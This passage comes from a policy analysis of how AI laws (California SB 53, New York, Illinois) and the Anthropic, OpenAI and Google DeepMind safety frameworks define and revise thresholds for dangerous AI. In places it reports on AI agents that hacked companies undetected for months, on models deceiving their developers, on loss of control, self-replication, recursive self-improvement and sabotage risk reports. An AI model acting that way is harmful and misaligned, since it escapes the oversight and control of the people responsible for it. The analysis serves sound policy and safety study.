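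6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 operations

That is about a fortieth of the threshold. On the most natural reading, the law does not cover the smaller model, even if it has kept most of the larger one's abilities and comes from a company the law otherwise covers.

The final definition improves on its predecessors by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original training run, so a developer cannot stay below 10^26 operations by dividing the work into stages. Commerce's 2024 proposal had left that point unclear. But a company becomes a "frontier developer" only if it has used, or intends to use, that much compute itself. SB 53 has no lower threshold for improving someone else's model, whereas SB 1047 would have covered a company that used 3 × 10^25 operations to improve a covered model, and the EU's guidelines use a similar one-third rule.

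The law has two tiers. A developer that passes only the compute threshold must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. The main duties apply only to developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In October 2025, outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

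The revenue threshold makes SB 53 less likely than the EU AI Act to cover too much. Many of the models trained with more than 10^26 operations will come from the same few rich companies, and smaller developers have few duties under the law. Its remaining weakness is mostly that it could cover too little. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations, which Heim and Koessler estimate would cost about $70 million, and would face only the lighter duties.

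### The Department of Technology's review

The department's task is to recommend each year "whether and how" to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The statute, which the California Department of Technology reproduces on its website, lists five factors for it to take into account:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. The department must align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes.
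2. Input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. Whether developers can tell, before they train or release a model, that the law will cover them.
4. How simple it is to work out who is covered.
5. Whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The last three closely follow the criteria in the expert report, and all favour compute and revenue over tests of what a model can do. None of the five concerns whether the measure tracks risk. The department must separately make sure that the definitions reflect the scientific literature, so it can consider such evidence. But SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's instruction to examine how much compute had gone into models likely to cause harm.

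The federal factor currently gives the department little guidance. President Trump revoked the 2023 order, and his own 2026 order contains no compute figure. A draft bill in the House of Representatives uses 10^26, in wording that matches the state laws. If Congress passed the bill, California would have a reason to keep the figure to match federal law, even though federal law would have taken it from the states.

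Unlike the EU AI Act, SB 53 settles whether the threshold should follow the most advanced models or a fixed level of capability. The department's recommendations must aim to make "frontier model" apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which points towards a higher threshold. If the largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since Grok 3 reached 4.6 × 10^26 operations in February 2025, they will reach between 6 × 10^27 and 9 × 10^27 by January 2027, at least sixty times the current threshold of 10^26. Even if growth has been slower, a model trained with 10^26 operations is hardly at the frontier any more.

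The law's findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledge that some models it leaves out, those from smaller companies or behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation. The department can mention such models in its report, but its instructions for updating the definition steer it away from including them.

The department accepted comments through a form on its website and said it would consider only those that arrived before 1 June 2026. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027 and does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. In August, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of reports that agencies owe the legislature, listed yearly deadlines up to 2039 but no filing date.

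The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the arrangement as a source of adaptability, but notes that the legislature has to adopt any update the department recommends. A bill that California passes in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to treat it as urgent. The new definition would then rest on comments at least 19 months old. At the rates of recent years, the largest training runs grow about 9- to 13-fold in 19 months, and the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about fivefold. A recommendation that was exactly right in June 2026 would therefore be well out of date when it took effect, whichever of these two trends the department had tried to follow.

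The Attorney General would also have had to consult and spend months on regulations. But the Attorney General could then have set a new number each year without a majority vote in both houses, whereas the yearly process now produces only a recommendation.

### Developers' own thresholds become enforceable

SB 53 requires each large developer to set its own thresholds for dangerous capability, rather than setting them in the law. The developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the law's name for a developer safety policy. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It must also cover the safeguards that follow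 from the developer's assessments, the use of outside testers, the protection of model weights, and risks from the developer's internal use of its own models.

These policies had been voluntary. Under SB 53, a company that violates its published framework breaks the law, and the Attorney General can sue. For example, a company's framework might require stronger security for any model that scores above 60% on a certain test of biological knowledge. If a model scores 65% and the company releases it without that security, the company has broken the law, even though no legislator chose the test or the threshold and no official approved either.

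The company may also change the number. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. In the example, it could lawfully raise the figure to 70% before the release if it explained why. It does not need anyone's consent, and it can publish its reasons after the change takes effect. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about the framework, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

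Developers can revise their own thresholds more easily than governments can revise any of the thresholds examined so far. A developer that finds its test no longer works can replace it in a day, whereas the Commerce Department took more than ten years to replace MTOPS. The same procedure lets a developer weaken a sound threshold because a competitor is catching up, provided only that it publishes its reasons. How well that requirement restrains developers depends on who reads the reasons and what those readers can do in response.

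Legal force may well also lead a company's lawyers to prefer vague commitments, because precise ones are easy to break and the breach is easy to prove. SB 53 does little to prevent this. The company has to describe its approach to each subject, but the committee's September analysis notes that the bill does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures. A mistaken threshold can at least be identified and corrected if it is precise, whereas a framework that promises "appropriate" safeguards for "significant" capabilities can keep the same wording for years while its meaning gradually changes.

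The penalties are small for the companies concerned. A maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the main duties. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $15 million for the same company. Publicity, the risk of lawsuits by others and SB 53's legal protection for whistleblowers may matter more than the fines.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 now cover the same kinds of models and companies. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), New York's original text added a $100 million cost condition and covered distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording.

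| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | September 2025 | Late 2025, amended March 2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Covered models | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Company revenue for the main duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Distilled models below 10^26 | No separate provision | Covered at first, removed in 2026 | No separate provision |
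| Changing the definition | Yearly recommendation by the Department of Technology; legislature decides | Legislature has amended it once | New legislation |

The Center for Data Innovation's comparison of the three states mentions a review duty only for California. Agencies in New York or Illinois may still have some role, but New York has so far changed its definition only by passing another law. It did so within months of the original, which shows that a legislature can move quickly. However, the change brought the definition closer to another state's wording and was not a response to new evidence about which models are dangerous.

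The provision on distilled models was the only one in the three laws that addressed a known way for models with strong abilities to fall below the threshold, and it would have worked only in part. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes it as covering smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys roughly 7 × 10^24 operations. The s1 distillation took about seven hours of H100 time, which costs tens of dollars to rent. If regulators counted only the cost of the distillation, hardly any developer would have reached $5 million.

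Michigan legislators have proposed a threshold based on spending instead of compute. According to the Reason Foundation, House Bill 4668 would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Spending is easy to audit and can be measured for any training method. But capable models would fall outside the bill's scope as computing became cheaper, as with SB 1047's cost condition.

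Uniform definitions save companies from having to work out their status separately in each state. KPMG (2026), the consultancy, suggests that the converging state laws could become a national standard in practice. All three laws also let developers meet certain duties by following federal rules that are substantially equivalent, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). But uniform definitions also give each state less reason to change its own first. If California alone raised its threshold to 10^27, developers would save little work because they would still have to comply with 10^26 in New York and Illinois. If it alone lowered the threshold, companies would complain about the mismatch.

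The Center for Data Innovation, a frequent critic of AI regulation, finds no strong technical basis for any of these definitions. It wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. That would account for distilled models and for compute spent on answering questions, which the present definition misses, but it would lose the early warning that compute provides. The Center for Data Innovation also complains that the threshold imposes audits and risk frameworks on harmless developers. This objection is weaker where most duties apply only once a company has $500 million in revenue.

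The state laws also differ in places. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California dropped the same requirement from SB 53 in 2025.

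### California's proposals of November 2026

A verbal definition can go out of date as quickly as a numerical one. In September 2025, legislators narrowed SB 53's list of reportable incidents, mostly to events that cause actual harm. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, whereas the July version had also included property damage. A year later, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) referred to AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. An agent that broke into a company's systems but injured nobody would probably not be reportable under SB 53, unless it had also deceived its own developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

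Newsom's order, signed on 18 September 2026, gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. In it, he asked for a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control. He also asked about independent inspectors inside companies' laboratories, independent checks of developers' frameworks, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. The order did not cover the definition of a frontier model.

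*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations, which came out two days after the deadline. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards. Independent bodies would test models during training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

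None of these headline proposals changes the 10^26 figure. The announcement refers to standards for "all AI companies". Read literally, that would make the threshold irrelevant to those standards, but the wording may just be loose. If legislators instead attach the new powers to SB 53's existing definition, which models the state can shut down will depend on a number that California adopted for transparency reports. The federal government similarly moved 10^26 from a reporting rule to an export licence. An emergency power particularly needs a wider definition, because a small model could cause the emergency.

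State standards would also stop developers from choosing their own tests and replacing them at will. This would prevent a company from quietly loosening its own requirements, but officials would have to select the tests and keep them up to date. In many cases, nobody has yet shown that those tests measure the danger.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, was one of two long reports on the state laws to appear shortly before the proposals. It lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that "will ground how California manages risks for years to come", and it defends SB 53 mainly as a way of producing evidence for later laws. However, the law's definition limits that evidence. Developers must report incidents only for models above 10^26 operations and are only encouraged to report others, so the state will learn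 much more about covered models than about dangerous models below the threshold. The state's first public summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, the same day as the Department of Technology's recommendations, so the department will not be able to use it this time.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Bailey's argument supports SB 53's flexible duties, which let companies decide how to assess risk, better than it supports the law's use of a fixed number to define which companies must do so.

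Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators should have the Department of Technology's report by then, but they will not yet have anyone to carry out the independent testing, because the criteria for organisations applying to do it are not due until 1 May 2027.

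## Anthropic's capability thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the research institute GovAI. The policy's thresholds describe what a model can do, and Anthropic needs only its own board's approval to change them. It issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

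### Safety levels and the first rules

The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs:

- ASL-1 covered models with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program.
- ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023, which could give some dangerous information but little that a search engine would not.
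- ASL-3 covered models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or have a limited ability to act on their own.
- ASL-4 and higher levels had no definition yet.

Each level required safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic also promised to retest its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), and at least every three months. A developer can calculate the effective compute of its own models, which is hard for outsiders to do. At recent rates of growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency, effective compute grows 11- to 14-fold a year, so a fourfold rise takes six to seven months.

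A model might become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic wanted tests that would trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would appear. If a model barely passed, its effective compute could then quadruple before the next test, and the dangerous level would still be 1.5 times as high.

Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 before training a model that reached ASL-3. A company that writes rules for a model it has already built will be tempted to write rules that the model satisfies.

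### The first revisions

Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short during the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy. Some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not designed to provide the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

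In October 2024, Version 2.0 relaxed two of the rules that Anthropic had broken. It extended the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to rush. It also dropped the sixfold buffer. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its change log that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how far a model was from a threshold. Anthropic would now have to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, instead of using tests fixed in advance.

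The same version removed the original policy's requirement of ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive without human help. The requirement had been in place for thirteen months. After the change, reaching that ability led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic wrote that it had chosen this ability to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought the ability called for ASL-3.

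Version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, dropped the promise to define the next level in advance. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels, so it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The change log records this decision, but the notice on the policy page mentions only the new commitment. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards 52 days after version 2.1 took effect.

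### Biological weapons

The threshold that led to ASL-3 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic worried most about biological ones. A model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such a weapon.

Nobody can directly test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, since a full test would involve making one. Anthropic instead tested parts of the task, such as knowledge of virology and the planning of laboratory work. A model that does badly on these parts could hardly help with the whole task, so low scores rule out the danger. High scores do not establish it, because a real attacker also needs materials and practical skill. The tests therefore stop being informative once models do well on all of them.

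Anthropic reached that point with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model's system card, the report on testing that Anthropic publishes with a new model, describes a trial in which volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. Each average was uncertain by 13 points in either direction. At the extremes of both ranges, the true ratio could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, so the model could have helped slightly or a great deal.

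Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May with ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that screen conversations for help with weapons and stronger protection of the model's weights. It said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold but could no longer clearly rule this out. The rule placed the burden of proof on the developer, so uncertainty led to more protection. Under a rule that required proof of danger, the same evidence would have allowed release without the new safeguards. A false alarm was also tolerable, since it would mainly mean that the classifiers blocked some harmless biology questions.

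Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed what ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 also excluded other sophisticated insiders and anyone else whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is reasonable for amateurs, but anyone who steals a model can run it without classifiers. It is unclear whether Anthropic could have met the older wording on 22 May.

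Anthropic's safeguards also had a gap that better tests of its models would not have revealed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company left the filters off on platforms where contractors talk to its models. The gap lasted eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the company's document. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this had raised the real-world risk, but it changed its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

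A higher threshold covers new kinds of weapon. In 2025 Anthropic defined it by how much a model could help a state programme with moderate resources. Since May 2026 Anthropic has asked whether a model can replace the experts, perhaps a few hundred people, whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing such weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this as the main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook other routes to a weapon.

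Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model above the lower threshold and, with some uncertainty, below the higher one. For the higher threshold, Anthropic plans to extend the ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 refers to "expanded biological safeguards" on it and two earlier models, so Anthropic seems to have again acted before finding that a model had crossed the higher threshold.

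### Tests of automated research

Version 2.0 introduced a threshold for AI that does AI research, out of concern that such a model could bring about every other dangerous ability faster than anyone can prepare. Version 2.1 split the threshold in two. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate progress. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own.

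As with biology, Anthropic relied on tests that could rule the ability out. In one, a model had to speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic estimated that a fourfold speed-up would take a skilled person four to eight hours. Opus 4 achieved about threefold in May 2025, and Opus 4.5 achieved more than sixteenfold six months later. Opus 4.5 also scored 0.604 on a broader set of research tasks, just above the threshold of 0.6 below which Anthropic would have ruled the ability out. The tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the results to be useful.

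Anthropic had responded to this situation in biology by turning on the safeguards. Here it relied on other evidence, mainly the opinions of staff who had used the model in their work. The results come from the system cards.

| Model | Staff surveyed | Question | Yes | Their estimates of how much more productive the model made them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 7 | Could it completely automate a junior researcher's work? | 0 | 15% to 100% |
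| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 | Has it crossed AI R&D-4? | 0 | Median 100%, mean 220% |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools? | 0 | Median 100%, mean 152% |

The answers were unanimous, but the samples were small. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, 0 out of 16 would be compatible with about 17% of all staff disagreeing. The 18 were mainly heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool. Two of them called Opus 4.5 a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats, so the outcome depended on how the group understood "fully automate". The respondents also worked for Anthropic, whose release plans their answers could affect.

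METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February survey was weak evidence because of its size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it released Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly stronger model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This commitment met much of the requirement attached to AI R&D-4 without Anthropic having to decide whether a model had reached it.

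### Version 3

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3 sets out two responses to each threshold, one that Anthropic plans to carry out regardless of what its competitors do and a more demanding one that it recommends to the whole industry. It states that Anthropic cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally.

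The reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to study advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The industry recommendation and Anthropic's own plan differ on security against theft. For automated research, the recommendation calls for roughly level 4 on the research organisation RAND's security scale, at which even a well-funded state would struggle to steal a model. Anthropic's plan is to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, assess its models' goals more systematically, and get better at attacking its own safeguards. These steps are useful, but a company could complete them all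 and still fall short of level 4.

Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model has made a strong case for its safety and Anthropic's own measures are weaker. It makes no promise to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation it wrote the new policy for.

In return, the policy adds two kinds of document. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from all of Anthropic's important models, including some it only uses internally. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. The policy also drops the fourfold rule, and Anthropic now publishes an extra analysis when it judges a new model to be "significantly more capable" than those it has already assessed. The policy doesn't define that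 phrase numerically.

GovAI found that the rewrite did not weaken existing safeguards. It valued the new documents, though these rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It preferred that a company be honest about limits rather than make commitments it would not keep. But it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Version 3 also has no equivalent of AI R&D-4. The current threshold for automated research requires either models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. A model that could do the work of every junior researcher would not necessarily meet either condition. The policy says that an earlier or more easily measured threshold might be sensible.

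### Measuring a doubling

Anthropic has a new test for the first condition, CoBench, in which models must find the cause of problems that the company's researchers have already solved. It excludes problems that Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, could reliably solve. Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%, but nobody can check that figure until such a model exists. The test also may not be very precise, since Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview.

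The second condition depends on what has to double, and Anthropic has changed the definition twice. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one. In April 2026, version 3.1 specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. If a normal year's improvement is equivalent to a ninefold rise in effective compute, a year at double the pace is equivalent to an 81-fold rise. In Anthropic's staff surveys of November and February, the median respondent reported a doubling of productivity, so by those estimates the company had already met a definition based on productivity, but not the April one. Such self-reports are probably too high. Productivity is also a poor guide to progress, since research needs compute and time for experiments as well, so the April definition is better.

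Version 3.4, in July, addressed the case where AI speeds up research while everything else slows down. If overall progress stays level, the threshold is not met, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect AI improving itself at an increasing rate, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The August Risk Report described the threshold as an early warning. Anthropic most fears a rise in effective compute of a thousandfold or more within a year, far above 81-fold. The report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen the private version of Anthropic's report and calculated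 an acceleration of 1.97 from its figures. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version also called it plausible that the true figure was above two, and that the public version left this out.

The measurement is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's broader study estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3. The true figure could therefore be well below the threshold or far above it. Outsiders cannot narrow the interval because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers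 move faster.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found the determination in a filing for the company's share offering and found no separate announcement. Anthropic based it on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it refers to a doubling that the company can "observe or expect". A day earlier, the system card for Mythos 5.2 had stated, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the system card assessed a single model, while the determination concerned the whole company's pace of progress.

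It is unclear which duties now apply. The policy requires a full outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, and the promises to delay also concern such models. It defines them as models that cross the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold through its expected pace but no existing model has crossed it, one can argue that neither duty has begun. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one of the measures it had planned to have in place by this point as complete in October. That measure is an automated system that looks for ways around Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

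### Repairs and reductions

Critics accuse Anthropic of loosening its commitments as they begin to constrain it, whereas the company says it is improving its policy as it learns. One way to judge between these accounts is to identify what each change allowed Anthropic to do that it had previously promised not to do.

| Change | What it newly allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication no longer triggers ASL-3 (October 2024) | Release a model with this ability under ASL-2 | Repair: Anthropic had misjudged the danger of the ability |
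| Sixfold buffer dropped (October 2024) | Little in practice, as nobody could measure the buffer | Repair |
| Testing interval doubled (October 2024) | Go six months without a full round of tests | Small reduction |
| Promise to define the next level dropped (March 2025) | Reach ASL-3 before defining tests for ASL-4 | Reduction |
| More insiders excluded (May 2025) | Meet ASL-3 with weaker defences against its own staff | Reduction |
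| AI R&D-4 removed (February 2026) | Automate junior research without crossing a research threshold | Reduction, partly offset by Risk Reports |
| Commitment to act alone dropped (February 2026) | Continue without safeguards it considers sufficient, if rivals do | Large reduction |
| Doubling redefined (April and July 2026) | Double researchers' productivity without crossing | Mostly repair |

The verdicts are debatable, particularly for AI R&D-4, which was both a poor measure and an inconvenient one. Anthropic could have repaired it by defining an entry-level researcher's work more exactly, but instead raised the threshold to a much higher level of ability. The timing also supports the critics, because three of the reductions came within eight weeks of when the old wording would have mattered or had already begun to matter.

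Other decisions by Anthropic do not fit the accusation. In May 2025 it turned on safeguards without a finding that required them, and in November 2026 it declared a threshold met on the basis of a forecast. Mowshowitz expects developers to change or ignore a threshold when a harmless model crosses it, and to act when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below it. He thinks a company should sometimes be free to relax its rules, but should need much stronger reasons when a model is about to cross a threshold.

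The difference between the two groups of decisions may be how much they would have delayed Anthropic. The classifiers were ready in May 2025, and using them did not delay the release of Opus 4. Defences against a determined state were not ready, and a promise to wait for them could have stopped the company's work for a long time. If so, Anthropic's thresholds have been fairly effective at getting it to use safeguards it already had, but much less effective at making it wait for ones it lacked.

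SB 53's duty to justify changes may not cover these thresholds, because Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses California's requirements in a separate compliance framework.

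## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's capability thresholds

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to test their models for severe risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). OpenAI's framework called for retesting a model after a twofold increase in effective compute, and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold increase.

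### OpenAI's four risk levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Autonomy included a model's ability to copy itself and to do AI research. OpenAI rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each category. A model was rated medium in cybersecurity if, for example, it made attackers more than twice as fast at key tasks. It was rated critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in any software without human help.

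OpenAI rated each model's risk before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the second rating was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. A critical rating was therefore meant to stop both development and release until safeguards reduced the risk.

OpenAI called its estimates of the levels "speculative" and expected to update them often. Its sample scorecard had the letters X and Y where test results would go. The company had decided what would follow from each rating before it had settled the tests for assigning ratings. This order was reasonable for a document labelled "beta", since no model was yet close to the higher levels.

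OpenAI was more exact about when to test. It would test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough.

### The 2025 revision

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new version dropped the low and medium levels, which had played no part in OpenAI's decisions. A model is now High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical ones need them during development too.

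OpenAI also set five criteria for tracking a risk:

- it is plausible, so that one can trace how the capability would lead to severe harm;
- it is measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for harm;
- it is severe;
- it is new, in that nobody could have done the same thing with the tools of 2021;
- its harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

| Risk | December 2023 | April 2025 |
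|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Tracked |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research only |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, under autonomy | Tracked |
| Self-replication | Tracked, under autonomy | Research only |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework |

OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the criteria and that many of the dangers of persuasion needed society-wide solutions. It said it would rely on its ban on political campaigning with its products and on investigations of misuse. The decision follows from the criteria, because a slow change in public opinion is hard to measure and has no clear moment of harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risks.

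The second criterion guards against premature codification by stopping OpenAI from attaching duties to a test that does not measure the danger. But it also means that a serious risk with no good test has no threshold. OpenAI later wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but defines no levels for it, and describes OpenAI's approach as exploratory.

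OpenAI loosened some thresholds in Version 2 and tightened others. Under the 2023 rules, it could not release a model rated high in autonomy until safeguards had lowered the rating. Since 2025, a model rated High in self-improvement has needed only stronger security. In cybersecurity, the Critical threshold became easier to reach. A model previously had to exploit flaws "across all software projects" to qualify, but now it has to do so only in many well-defended critical systems. The change log omits both changes, and Mowshowitz warned readers that it was incomplete.

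One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical self-improvement could identify the threshold too late to be useful. A model meets it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. After three months, AI would have made about 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before OpenAI could confirm that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and offers an earlier one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is harder to measure.

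### Adjusting to a rival's safeguards

Version 2 also lets OpenAI change its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards for that capability only if it:

1. judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk;
2. publicly acknowledges the change;
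3. stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards on one model prevent less harm when an attacker can get the same help from another. US officials reasoned similarly when they raised the export limits on computers that buyers could get elsewhere.

The argument is weaker when several developers use it. Each can say that it adds little to the existing risk, but several poorly guarded models are harder to deal with than one, which its developer might repair or withdraw. The third condition requires OpenAI's safeguards to be stronger than those of its least careful rival but doesn't specify by how much. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the first condition, so the duty to announce a change is the easiest part for outsiders to check. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its main August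 and September 2026 statements about Astra, the first model it rated Critical.

### Treating a model as High

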